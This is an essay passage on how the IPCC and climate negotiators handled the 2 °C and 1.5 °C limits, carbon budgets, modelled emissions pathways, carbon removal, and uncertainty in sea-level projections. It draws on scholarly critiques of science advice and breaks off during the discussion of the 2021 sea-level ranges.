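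The 2 °C limit survived partly because it was vague. A concentration limit would have fixed fairly precisely how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit. A temperature limit was easier to explain and left more room to argue about that amount and about who should make the cuts. China suggested energy efficiency as the benchmark but found little support. Many of the poorest and most vulnerable countries wanted 1.5 °C, and Bolivia proposed 1 °C. The large emerging economies, under pressure from these countries and the EU, accepted 2 °C at a meeting of major economies in July 2009 and again that December at the Copenhagen climate summit.

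The Copenhagen Accord recognised "the scientific view" that the increase in global temperature should be below 2 °C. Cointe and colleagues write that scientists, wary of prescribing policy, had never clearly said this. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016), Reto Knutti and co-authors similarly wrote that no scientific assessment had clearly justified or defended 2 °C as a safe level of warming, and that science alone could not determine what was safe.

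The politicians presented their own choice as the scientists' advice, which spared them from defending it as a choice. This is nearly the reverse of the stealth advocacy that Pielke warns about. A panel that refuses to recommend a limit does not necessarily prevent politicians from doing this, and might even make it easier, because nobody can check their version against an official recommendation.

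### Scientists and negotiators in the same room

A year later, in Cancún, governments adopted 2 °C as their long-term goal. According to IISD (2015), they also agreed to review periodically whether the goal was adequate in light of the convention's objective. For the first review, from 2013 to 2015, they set up a "structured expert dialogue", in which scientists answered negotiators' questions face to face.

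The format of the structured expert dialogue was quite unlike that of an IPCC approval session. More than 70 experts took part, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015). According to a paper published by the IPCC (2016), they held four meetings over eleven days, with 60 presentations as starting points for discussion, and the two co-facilitators then wrote a summary of about 30 pages with ten main messages. The paper reports that participants almost unanimously thought the dialogue had served its purpose well, but Andreas Fischlin, who wrote the paper, was one of the co-facilitators.

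The first message of the dialogue's report was that a temperature limit works well as a long-term goal. AirClim (2015) highlights the fifth, which concluded that the "guardrail" concept, in which warming of up to 2 °C counts as safe, was inadequate. The report preferred to treat 2 °C as an upper limit, "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended", with less warming being better. It noted that significant impacts were already occurring and that many poor people would remain at very high risk even below 2 °C. It acknowledged that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust, but said governments should still try to push the line as low as possible.

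That is more or less a recommendation, and it goes further than the burning embers did. It helped that governments had already chosen a goal and asked whether it was good enough, and that they had not given themselves a line-by-line veto over the co-facilitators' summary.

The summary had less authority as a result. The UNFCCC's *Report of Experts Dialogue on 2013-2015 Review Released* (2015) described the findings as the views of experts and governments, and said they did not take precedence over the IPCC's latest assessment. When negotiators met in Bonn that June, some countries warned against picking and choosing from the findings. Chiew's *2013-2015 Review* reports that four rounds of informal talks, one lasting six hours, failed to produce agreement on how to handle the document. Governments postponed the matter until the Paris summit in December.

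The Paris Agreement commits countries to keeping warming "well below" 2 °C while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. This resembles the structured expert dialogue's advice to treat 2 °C as an upper limit and prefer something lower. It is hard to say how much the dialogue contributed. Small island states had been demanding 1.5 °C since before Copenhagen, and *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) traces the new figure to political pressure within the negotiations. The dialogue probably helped these states most by making it difficult to argue that 2 °C was safe.

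### The report governments asked for

After adopting the new aim, governments asked the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming and on ways to stay within it. This order was unusual because they had written the number into a treaty before the panel had properly assessed it. *1.5 Degrees Was Never the End of the World*, an article in The Atlantic, says most climate scientists thought staying below 1.5 °C was unrealistic.

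The IPCC published *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* in October 2018. Much of its summary compares the two levels named in the Paris Agreement.

| Projected effect | At 1.5 °C | At 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Decline of warm-water coral reefs | A further 70–90% | More than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one per century | At least one per decade |
| Insect species losing over half their range | 6% | 18% |
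| Plant species losing over half their range | 8% | 16% |
| Vertebrate species losing over half their range | 4% | 8% |
| Sea-level rise by 2100 | 26–77 cm | About 10 cm more |

These differences are large for half a degree, and the coral figures were a strong argument for the lower limit, though they also show that most reefs would still be lost at 1.5 °C. The comparison does not establish 1.5 °C as the right limit. A similar table for 1 °C and 1.5 °C would presumably have favoured 1 °C, because less warming nearly always means less damage. To choose a limit, governments also had to consider how fast they could cut emissions and what the cuts would cost. The report covered that too, using carbon budgets among other tools.

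Governments had approved the report's summary line by line, but two months later, at the December 2018 climate summit in Katowice, Poland, they could not agree on whether to "welcome" the report. Most countries wanted to, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The talks required consensus, so the disputed passage was dropped. The summit's final decision instead welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

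The choice of verb mattered because welcoming the report could look like accepting 1.5 °C as the standard for judging national policies. The United States had already declared in October, when the panel accepted the report, that acceptance did not imply endorsement of its findings. Government approval evidently protects a summary less than supporters of the approval process hope when the findings are tied to a limit that some of those governments dislike.

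### Did the IPCC prescribe 1.5 °C in effect?

Cointe and Guillemot write that the IPCC "endorsed this policy-driven target when it produced the Special Report". *Threshold, budget and deadline* is more cautious. It accepts that the panel never explicitly prescribed 1.5 °C or 2 °C, but argues that the "reasons for concern" and the "burning embers" diagram were critical in establishing the idea of a temperature threshold.

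Neither criticism contradicts Knutti and co-authors, who wrote about 2 °C two years before the special report appeared. They were right that no assessment had shown 2 °C to be safe, and the later report did not show that 1.5 °C was safe either. The critics object to the influence of a long, authoritative report on one number, which draws attention to that number, encourages researchers to model it and gives campaigners a document to quote. A government that thought 1.7 °C was a sensible compromise would have had much less material to support its position.

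"Endorsed" still seems too strong, because governments chose both numbers and asked for the study. If the IPCC had refused because the target looked unrealistic, it would also have taken a side, against the countries with the most to lose. The fairer criticism is that comparing only two levels makes them look like the only options. The burning embers avoid this because readers can look up any temperature on their continuous scale. Their history suggests that people will still extract a threshold, but at least readers have to choose it themselves.

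Since 2018, 1.5 °C has largely displaced 2 °C in public debate. In Prothom Alo's 2023 article *Dreaming the impossible dream*, Béatrice Cointe asked how "an almost impossible target" had become the point of reference for climate action. At the time, the IPCC thought the first full year at or above 1.5 °C could easily come within a decade. It came in 2024, which the World Meteorological Organization put at about 1.55 °C above the pre-industrial level. Warming in 2025 was slightly below 1.5 °C.

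Scientists take the Paris limit to refer to long-term warming, so they do not treat one hot year as a breach. Long-term warming had reached roughly 1.4 °C by the end of 2025. Short-term readings vary widely. *Why 1.5° C Matters* (Allen, 2023) notes that global temperatures in September 2023 were close to 1.9 °C above pre-industrial levels. Scientists usually average over about 20 years to smooth out this variation. But a 20-year average ending today describes the climate of about ten years ago, so they must either add a forecast to the measurements or wait another decade to learn when the world passed the limit.

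## Carbon budgets and emissions pathways: answers that start with "if"

Once governments had set a temperature limit, they needed to know what it would take to stay within it. Climate scientists answer with conditional statements. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that the world can still emit with a given chance of staying within a given limit. An emissions pathway is one possible course for emissions over the century, together with the energy, land and money it would need. In conditional pathway mapping, scientists present pathways for several limits side by side and leave the choice to governments. The IPCC's reports on cutting emissions are the most developed example.

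### Deriving the budget

Warming rises almost linearly with the total CO2 that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's 2021 summary estimates 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes), with a likely range from 0.27 °C to 0.63 °C. A tonne emitted in 1970 causes about as much warming as one emitted in 2030, so a temperature limit can be converted into a limit on total emissions. Few risks follow such a simple relationship, and those from AI do not.

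The part of the total that remains is:

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − later warming from past CO2 − future warming from other pollutants) ÷ warming per tonne − CO2 from feedbacks

"Later warming" is any further warming after net emissions reach zero. The best estimate is about zero, though the actual amount could be somewhat higher or lower. The other pollutants include methane, which warms the planet, and aerosols, which cool it, so cleaner air reduces that cooling. Feedbacks include CO2 released by thawing permafrost.

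By a rough calculation, a limit of 1.5 °C left a budget of about 140 Gt of CO2 at the start of 2026. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, and scientists expect other pollutants to add about 0.10 °C, which leaves 0.16 °C for CO2. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt, that allows about 360 Gt, counted from the middle of the decade. People emitted 213 Gt between then and the end of 2025. Subtracting that and another 7 Gt for feedbacks gives the 140 Gt. *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (Climate Change Tracker, 2026) reports 130 Gt, from a fuller calculation, for a 50% chance of staying within the limit.

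A budget with a better chance of success has to be calculated with a steeper slope, to allow for a climate that warms more per tonne of CO2. With a slope of 0.63 °C per 1,000 Gt instead of 0.45 °C, the same calculation gives about 34 Gt. The published budget for an 83% chance is 30 Gt.

### What the reader chooses

The IPCC's 2021 summary gave these budgets, in Gt of CO2 from the start of 2020:

| Limit | 17% chance | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
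|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 900 | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1.7 °C | 1,450 | 1,050 | 850 | 700 | 550 |
| 2 °C | 2,300 | 1,700 | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

Scientists supply the numbers in the table's cells, but the IPCC does not recommend a row or a column. The reader picks the row by judging how much warming to accept and the column by judging how much risk of failure to accept.

The figure of 900 Gt appears twice, at opposite corners. One government could describe a plan to emit that much CO2 as having a small chance of keeping warming within 1.5 °C, and another could describe the same plan as having a good chance of keeping it within 2 °C. A government that announces a temperature limit without the odds of meeting it has therefore said little about what it will do.

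The IPCC's budgets also depend on a choice about other pollutants, shown in a column at the edge of the table. Larger or smaller cuts in those pollutants could move any of these budgets by 220 Gt or more. The estimates for 2026 assume that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050, and a reader who looks only at the row and the column accepts that assumption without seeing it. If governments don't require cattle farmers and gas companies to make those cuts, power stations and cars have to emit less CO2 for the same warming limit. Reto Knutti and two colleagues write in Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026) that net-zero CO2 targets need strict methane cuts alongside them.

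The percentages also look more exact than they are. They cover uncertainty about the slope and some feedbacks, but not about what the climate does after emissions reach net zero. The IPCC acknowledges this omission in a note under the table and puts the missing uncertainty at 420 Gt in either direction, more than three times the current 1.5 °C budget. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* raises this sort of difficulty for Jeffrey's view that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. The chapter argues that the view works in fields where scientists' choices of method add little further uncertainty, and that climate science is not one of them.

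### How much is left

In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* put the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 150 Gt. The project expects the world to emit 43.3 Gt in 2026, and at that rate the budget would last less than four years. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) estimated a budget of 1,055 Gt for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 2 °C, or about 25 years of current emissions.

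The 1.5 °C budget has fallen from 500 Gt at the start of 2020 to roughly 130 Gt at the start of 2026. Emissions explain about 250 Gt of the drop. Most of the rest came from revised science, especially a larger estimate of the warming that aerosols have offset. With so little left, small revisions matter a lot. A change of 0.02 °C in the estimate of warming so far moves the budget by about 44 Gt, a year of emissions. In the latest update, the budget estimate stayed at 130 Gt even though the world had emitted another 42 Gt, because human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected, according to Climate Change Tracker.

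The Global Carbon Project's announcement describes the 150 Gt as what people can emit before warming reaches 1.5 °C, without giving the odds. The project's previous edition used 50%, so the new figure presumably does too. "Less than four years" is then the answer for someone who accepts a 50% chance of staying within the limit, though without the odds it reads like a physical fact. For someone who wants an 83% chance, Climate Change Tracker expected the budget to run out during 2026.

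### How models produce pathways

A carbon budget limits total emissions but doesn't show how to stay within that limit. To work that out, researchers use integrated assessment models, which are computer models of the economy, energy, land use and climate. A modeller enters a climate goal and assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of each technology. Many of these models then search for the cheapest way to reach the goal over the whole century. The output is a pathway showing how much coal, wind power or forest the world uses in each decade, and at what cost.

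To estimate the odds of meeting a temperature limit, researchers run the resulting emissions through a climate model many times, varying how strongly the climate responds. Mercure et al. (2018), for example, linked models of technology choice and of the carbon cycle to produce a detailed set of policies with a better than 66% chance of keeping warming below 2 °C.

Which pathway is cheapest depends on the discount rate, which shrinks future costs relative to present ones. At 5% a year, a common choice, spending $200 to remove a tonne of CO2 in 2080 counts as about $14 today. A model using that rate will tend to postpone expensive work, and the choice of 5% does not come from climate science.

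For its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC collected more than 3,000 scenarios from research groups. It was able to check 1,202 of them and classify them by the warming they would probably cause.

| Category | Warming this century | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Ends below 1.5 °C (over 50% chance), with little or no overshoot | 97 |
| C2 | Returns below 1.5 °C (over 50%) after a high overshoot | 133 |
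| C3 | Stays below 2 °C (over 67%) | 311 |
| C4 | Stays below 2 °C (over 50%) | 159 |
| C5 | Stays below 2.5 °C (over 50%) | 212 |
| C6 | Stays below 3 °C (over 50%) | 97 |
| C7 | Stays below 4 °C (over 50%) | 164 |
| C8 | Exceeds 4 °C (at least 50%) | 29 |

C3 and C4 have the same temperature limit but different odds of staying within it. The difference between C1 and C2 is how far the temperature exceeds 1.5 °C before reaching the same end point. Even C1 allows up to a 67% chance of passing 1.5 °C at some point, which is not obvious from its usual description as "1.5 °C with no or limited overshoot". The counts in the last column reflect which scenarios researchers found interesting or had funding to run, so they don't indicate what will happen.

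The condition in a conditional statement can also become impossible to meet. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a breach of 1.5 °C unavoidable, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. In UNEP's lowest remaining pathway, warming peaks at about 1.7–1.8 °C around mid-century and then falls. C1, the strictest of the 2022 categories, allows an overshoot of only about 0.1 °C, so by that estimate it is already out of reach.

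### Edenhofer and Kowarsch's cartography

*Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) turned this practice into a theory of what assessment panels should do. The title extends Edenhofer's comparison of scientists to mapmakers. The paper rejects two familiar arrangements. In one, experts recommend both the goal and the policy. In the other, politicians set the goal and experts look for the best means, assuming they can do so without value judgments.

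The objection to both is that nobody can judge a goal properly before learning what the means of reaching it would do. Edenhofer and Kowarsch take this from the philosopher John Dewey, who treated goals as hypotheses to revise in the light of their consequences. In their example, a government wants to stay below 2 °C at the lowest cost. Carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy look like the right tools, but in the models they lead to heavy use of bioenergy, meaning fuel from crops. Growing those crops raises food prices and drives farmers to clear land elsewhere, which releases greenhouse gases. Food security therefore has to become a goal too, and the government may then want to weigh its aims differently, and might even give up the 2 °C limit.

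An assessment on this model has three stages:

1. Experts and the people affected define the problem together, including any disagreement about what the problem is.
2. Experts map several pathways, each with its goal, its means and its side effects, and state the assumptions and values behind them.
3. After governments have chosen and acted, experts check what happened and redraw the map.

The public debate and the decision come between the last two stages, and experts have no special role in either. The experts need to agree only that the account of each pathway is sound, even if they disagree about which pathway is best.

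This goes further than Pielke's honest broker, because the goal is open to discussion as well as the options. It also offers some protection against a repeat of Copenhagen, where governments presented 2 °C as "the scientific view". If a report sets out several workable pathways, politicians find it harder to claim that science left them no choice.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge that the 2014 report followed the model only in part. They wanted future reports to show how the world would look at 1.5, 2 and 3.5 °C, with climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions side by side. The IPCC covers damage and costs in separate working groups, which they wanted to merge. They also repeated Edenhofer's call to evaluate past policies. In PIK's *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, Kowarsch describes this as learning by doing.

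### Can experts hand over the choice?

Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that scientific work involves value judgments, and hope to leave the important ones to policymakers by offering alternatives. In *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising* (2017), the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown test this model against the problem of inductive risk. They argue that experts make too many such value judgments while working out the alternatives, and that these judgments are too entangled to hand over to policymakers. *Climate science advice and values* (2024), a student thesis on the same model, also concludes that deferring the choice does not work.

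Suppose a pathway depends on only ten modelling choices, such as the discount rate or the price of solar panels, with two reasonable settings for each. The possible combinations would produce 1,024 pathways. No minister will read that many, so experts have to select some, and their selection favours some values over others. Edenhofer and Kowarsch concede this and quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider: "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." They propose involving policymakers and other affected groups in the selection and making sure that the pathways reflect rival political views.

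It is a partial remedy, but the objection is weaker than it may seem. Many of the 1,024 maps would look much alike, and modellers can find out which choices matter by changing them one at a time. A panel can then show the few choices that matter and mention the rest. The result still reflects the experts' values, though fewer of them than a recommendation would.

Havstad and Brown object to the word "neutral", which they consider misleading, but they do not conclude that the IPCC should start recommending policies. In Mahony's paraphrase, the panel's position is that something needs to be done and that there is a range of things one might do. That position is neutral between the options but not about whether to act. Brown and Havstad also argue, in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, that a public institution like science has to trade authority against autonomy.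 By that reasoning, experts who want their map to guide governments should expect outsiders to have some say in drawing it, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch propose.

Another worry is that experts leave too much of the judgment to others. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, criticises Betz's defence of value-free science, which relies on hedging. He argues that this approach breaks a reasonable ethical rule against passing the buck, since scientists ought to offer their judgment when others need it. The criticism would apply to a panel that said only that further emissions might breach 1.5 °C, but it mostly doesn't apply to the carbon budget table, because the table gives specific numbers.

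### How carbon removal got onto the map

The hardest test of pathway mapping is how it has handled the removal of CO2 from the air. Most of the debate is about bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Farmers grow crops that absorb CO2, power stations burn them, and equipment captures the CO2 and buries it. In theory, this generates electricity while removing more CO2 from the air than it emits.

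*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) traces how bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) entered the IPCC's scenarios. In 2006 the panel decided that outside modellers should produce the next set, so that it would assess scenarios without writing them. An expert meeting in 2007 chose a few representative pathways, defined by how much extra heat the atmosphere would trap in 2100. The lowest would be either 2.9 or 2.6 watts per square metre. Only one research group had produced a 2.6 pathway, and it depended on BECCS at a scale nobody had tried. The group itself doubted that the pathway was feasible and regarded it as exploratory.

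Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving the pathway out would be policy-prescriptive, because governments would then never see that future assessed. The IPCC agreed to consider it and set up a committee to check whether its assumptions and calculations were sound and whether other models could reproduce the result. Four modelling teams reproduced it, all relying on BECCS. The committee noted that the assumptions about technology and institutions would be "very challenging to achieve", but still recommended the pathway.

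So the check showed that the sums worked, but it could not show that countries would turn over huge areas of farmland to fuel crops. Earlier IPCC scenarios had started from stories about how societies might develop, and Beck and Mahony suspect that BECCS would have been hard to fit into those. Starting from a physical target in 2100 made it easier to include. They argue that the IPCC's pathways then helped to make large-scale removal seem normal.

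Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters made this criticism more bluntly in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016), a commentary in *Science*. They called reliance on these technologies a gamble rather than an insurance policy. If the technologies don't remove the carbon as planned, the emissions will already have happened, and the people harmed will mostly be those who did least to cause the warming. Anderson and Peters wanted governments to plan on the assumption that removal would not work at scale.

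Modellers responded with the argument from 2007 that excluding a pathway also steers policy. They also said they had stated their assumptions openly, which Beck and Mahony grant. Their most useful response was to produce different pathways. In 2018 Detlef van Vuuren, whose group had created the original 2.6 scenario, and colleagues published alternatives that relied on changes in diet and lifestyle, faster electrification and deeper cuts in other gases. These greatly reduced the need for removal but did not eliminate it. The IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C, published the same year, illustrated four pathways whose use of BECCS over the century ranged from none to almost 1,200 Gt, or about 28 years of today's emissions.

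Joeri Rogelj and colleagues went further in *Nature* in 2019. They accepted that setting a target only for 2100 tends to make models overshoot it and remove carbon dioxide afterwards, and proposed that modellers cap peak warming instead. This conceded much of the critics' argument. The early pathways had made carbon removal look necessary to meet the temperature goal, when it was partly a result of the discount rate and the target date.

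It is harder to show that the modelled pathways caused governments to delay. According to Carbon Brief, the UN Environment Programme's lowest-overshoot pathway needs emissions to fall 45% by 2035 even as carbon removal expands, and countries' current pledges would cut them by 11–15%. The pledges fall short even of a pathway that assumes removal, so over-optimistic modelling can't be the whole explanation. The critics could reply that the promise of later removal made early failure feel less serious, but this can't be tested because we can't observe what governments would have done in the 2010s without that promise.

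Carbon removal has barely started. The Global Carbon Project calculates that the new methods, which exclude planting trees, offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions a year, or about 2 million tonnes. The pathways that rely more heavily on removal need billions of tonnes a year. With warming about to pass 1.5 °C, any route back depends on closing that gap. The IPCC expects that even after temperatures began to fall, sea-level rise would take centuries to millennia to reverse.

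## Sea-level rise in 2007: a panel facing thin evidence

Scientists can calculate carbon budgets because they understand fairly well how CO2 warms the planet, but sometimes a panel has to report on a risk that nobody can yet model. In 2007 the IPCC had to project sea-level rise while the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica were changing in ways that computer models could not reproduce. It projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. That range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, but many readers took 59 cm as the worst case.

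### How the authors arrived at 59 cm

Ice sheets lose ice through surface melting and through glaciers sliding into the sea. Models of the time could simulate the melting tolerably well, but not the sliding. In early 2002 a large section of Larsen B, a floating ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within about five weeks. The glaciers behind it then sped up, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. The models captured neither the break-up nor the acceleration.

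On RealClimate, Stefan Rahmstorf (2007) broke down the IPCC's best estimate for its warmest scenario. He is a climate scientist and was in the German delegation when governments approved the summary.

| Source of sea-level rise by 2095, warmest scenario | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| Expansion of warming seawater | 28 cm |
| Glaciers and ice caps outside Greenland and Antarctica | 12 cm |
| Ice sheets: melting minus snowfall | −3 cm |
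| Ice sheets: recent acceleration in flow, continuing unchanged | 3 cm |
| Total | 40 cm |

The third figure is negative because the IPCC expected extra snow on Antarctica to outweigh the melting in Greenland. Greenland alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 m, yet the two ice sheets together added nothing to the projected total. The 59 cm figure is the top of the model range for the same scenario.

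The IPCC calculated the 3 cm for ice flow by assuming that the recent loss from Antarctica, plus half the loss from Greenland, would continue at its 1993–2003 rate. In the full chapter, it also tried two other assumptions. If the acceleration was temporary, the sea would rise 2 cm less. If ice flow kept increasing in step with global temperature, the top of the range would go up by 10 to 20 cm. The IPCC wrote that it could not assess the likelihood of any of the three, but it put only the first in the summary's table.

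According to *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013), the panel's authors had at least three other options. They could have used the existing ice-sheet models with a warning, set out several rough estimates side by side, or called their result a probable lower bound. They considered the rough estimates but rejected them, partly because that research was still emerging and had not yet passed peer review.

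O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer studied these deliberations in a 2012 paper. As Brysse and colleagues summarise it, the outcome depended on the state of the science, the IPCC's rules and which scientists happened to be in the group. Several IPCC authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgment possible with the information they had.

That defence is partly reasonable. The panel had good grounds for refusing to forecast the ice flow, but its total for sea-level rise needed a figure for every part. Holding the flow constant was itself a forecast, and few specialists would have defended it.

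### How the caveat read, and how people read it

The summary disclosed the omission. The column of figures was headed "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". A bullet point below the table explained that the published literature gave no basis for including these changes, and mentioned the possible extra 10 to 20 cm. It added that larger values "cannot be excluded", but that the panel understood the effects too poorly to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound.

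Many readers missed this. Armbruster (2007), in *NY Times uncritically cited "statistician" and discredited global-warming skeptic Bjorn Lomborg*, noted that a New York Times science writer had reported in March 2007 that the IPCC expected seas to rise "a maximum of 23 inches" (59 cm). Gattuso (2007), in the think-tank article *March of the Lemmings*, presented the range as good news that the media had ignored, because the upper estimate in the IPCC's previous report was higher.

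The previous report, from 2001, gave a top figure of 88 cm, which included an allowance for uncertainty about ice on land. Without the allowance it was 70 cm. Rahmstorf calculated that using the 2007 report's end date lowers this to 65 cm, and using its statistical range takes off another 3 cm. On a like-for-like basis, the top figure had therefore fallen from about 62 cm to 59 cm. Scientists had meanwhile become less sure about the ice sheets, so they had moved that uncertainty out of the table and into the text. The IPCC attributed its narrower ranges mainly to better information about some of the contributions, but most of the apparent fall from 88 cm to 59 cm came from dropping the allowance for land ice.

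Some delegates asked for a direct comparison with the 2001 figures, but the meeting decided that a detailed one would be too complicated. The German delegation proposed taking ice flow out of the table so that readers could see exactly what the range covered. Nobody supported the proposal, and the authors objected partly because they could not recalculate the numbers quickly. In 2007 a government delegation wanted the caveat to be clearer, whereas in the later fight in Berlin governments deleted material that the authors wanted to keep.

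The 59 cm figure was already in circulation when the IPCC strengthened the wording later that year. In the synthesis report chapter *Projected climate change and its impacts* (2007), it wrote that the top figures were "not to be considered upper bounds for sea level rise".

In September 2007, Michael Oppenheimer and three co-authors argued in the journal *Science* that the IPCC's pursuit of consensus had focused attention on expected outcomes and played down extreme ones. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprints much of the article. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group, and several colleagues called the article misleading and pointed to the caveats in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that "numbers are powerful", whereas readers often ignore qualifications. The press coverage supports them. Solomon and her colleagues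 were right that the summary contained caveats, but caveats that most readers skip are of little help to a government planning its sea defences.

### Whether panels lean towards caution

Brysse and colleagues think the sea-level range is part of a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than a reassuring one. This is a case of inductive risk in which professional habit, instead of the harm each error would do, determines how much evidence is enough. Brysse and colleagues suspect the effect is stronger in panels than in individuals. Soon after the 2007 report, several scientists published their own estimates, some as high as 2 m.

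Part of their evidence comes from ozone research. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that climate scientists' best guesses for many scenarios were worse than the ones in the IPCC's report. His claim would be damning if he had written part of the sea-level chapter, but he is an ozone specialist, so it is closer to hearsay.

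They also compared the IPCC's earlier projections with what happened. The 2001 report had projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, had instead overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that a later comparison by two Tulane researchers found the mid-1990s projections "remarkably accurate". The IPCC's most likely value had been 8 cm and the sea rose 9 cm, according to heise online's *Climate change*. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found that regional projections generally fit the measurements but tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water and ice.

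The projections in the Tulane result underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by 2 cm, and the total was nearly right because other errors partly cancelled that one. Any very large rise would also have to come from the ice sheets. An accurate forecast of the average over 30 years is little evidence about an unlikely collapse later on.

So there is fairly good evidence of caution about ice sheets but only weak evidence of a general bias. Brysse and colleagues examined only a handful of quantities, and three of the four researchers also wrote the 2012 study of the IPCC's deliberations, so the two papers are hardly independent. There is also a danger that anyone convinced that panels always understate risks will treat every moderate finding as proof that the truth is worse, so that no evidence could reassure them.

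### Separating confidence from likelihood

In 2010 the IPCC gave its authors new guidance on describing uncertainty. The guidance keeps two questions apart. Confidence describes how good the basis for a finding is, and runs from very low to very high. Authors judge it from the amount and quality of the evidence and from how far experts agree. Likelihood is the probability that something has happened or will happen, and each term has a fixed meaning:

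| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The 2007 report had also used both kinds of term, but it blurred the difference by defining its confidence levels as odds, such as eight chances in ten. An expert can, for example, be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. With the ice sheets, by contrast, nobody had a good basis for saying whether a large rise was probable. Under the new guidance, a panel can report that it has low confidence in any estimate and give no probability. The guidance also encourages authors to describe unlikely outcomes that would have serious consequences.

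The two scales are easy to confuse, however. "Low confidence" in a rise of 2 m sounds like "2 m is unlikely", which is a different claim. "Likely" can also mislead, because there may be up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside a likely range. The IPCC's 2013 report gave such a range, reaching 98 cm for its highest scenario. The report now included 3 to 20 cm for changes in ice flow, according to Live Science's *Rough Waters Ahead*. It also warned that a collapse in Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre. Although the number was better labelled than in 2007, a New York Times contributor repeated that year's mistake by calling 98 cm the report's "worst case". Stand-Up Economist's *my lte to the ny times about how scientists got climate change so wrong* corrected him.

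### Asking experts for probabilities

If no model can produce a probability, a panel can ask experts for one. In a 2002 survey, experts put the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet would rapidly disintegrate within 200 years at 5%, according to O'Reilly's slides in *The Future of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet*. Oppenheimer and his co-authors complained in 2007 that the IPCC could have used this kind of evidence for the longer term.

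Structured expert elicitation is a stricter version of such a survey. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall applied it to the ice sheets in a 2013 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. The method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, works roughly as follows:

1. Experts answer test questions from their field to which the organisers know the answers. For each they give a central estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth.
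2. The organisers score them. Experts whose ranges miss the truth too often lose weight, and so do those whose ranges are so wide that they are uninformative.
3. The experts answer the real questions in the same form, and the organisers combine the answers using the weights.

Bamber and Aspinall's experts gave a median of 29 cm for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. The IPCC's best estimate in 2007 had been about zero. In 2019 Bamber, Aspinall, Cooke, Oppenheimer and Robert Kopp published a larger exercise with 22 experts. For a world 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, the median ice-sheet contribution was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. Adding the other sources of sea-level rise brought that upper figure to over 2 m. For 2 °C of warming, the median ice-sheet contribution was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. The experts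 had become less certain since the earlier report, despite several more years of research.

With such numbers a panel can make a conditional statement that was impossible in 2007. If a port authority expects 5 °C of warming, and decides for itself to accept no more than a 5% chance that sea-level rise by 2100 will exceed what its defences can handle, it should plan for a rise of more than 2 m.

The drawback is that the resulting number looks more solid than it is. It reflects the beliefs of a small group, weighted in a way that can give a few of them most of the influence. Doing well on questions with known answers doesn't prove that someone can foresee the collapse of an ice sheet, which no scientist has ever observed. A panel that prints "178 cm" without explaining where it came from may avoid false reassurance, but it misleads readers about how precise the estimate is.

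### A likely range and a case beyond it

In its 2021 report, the IPCC combined these approaches. It gave a likely range for each emissions scenario and separately described a low-likelihood, high-impact case that it could not rule out.

| Emissions | Rise by 2100, compared with 1995–2014 |
|---|---|
| Low | 32–62 cm (likely range) |
| Intermediate | 44–76 cm (likely range) |
| Very high | 63–101 cm (likely range) |
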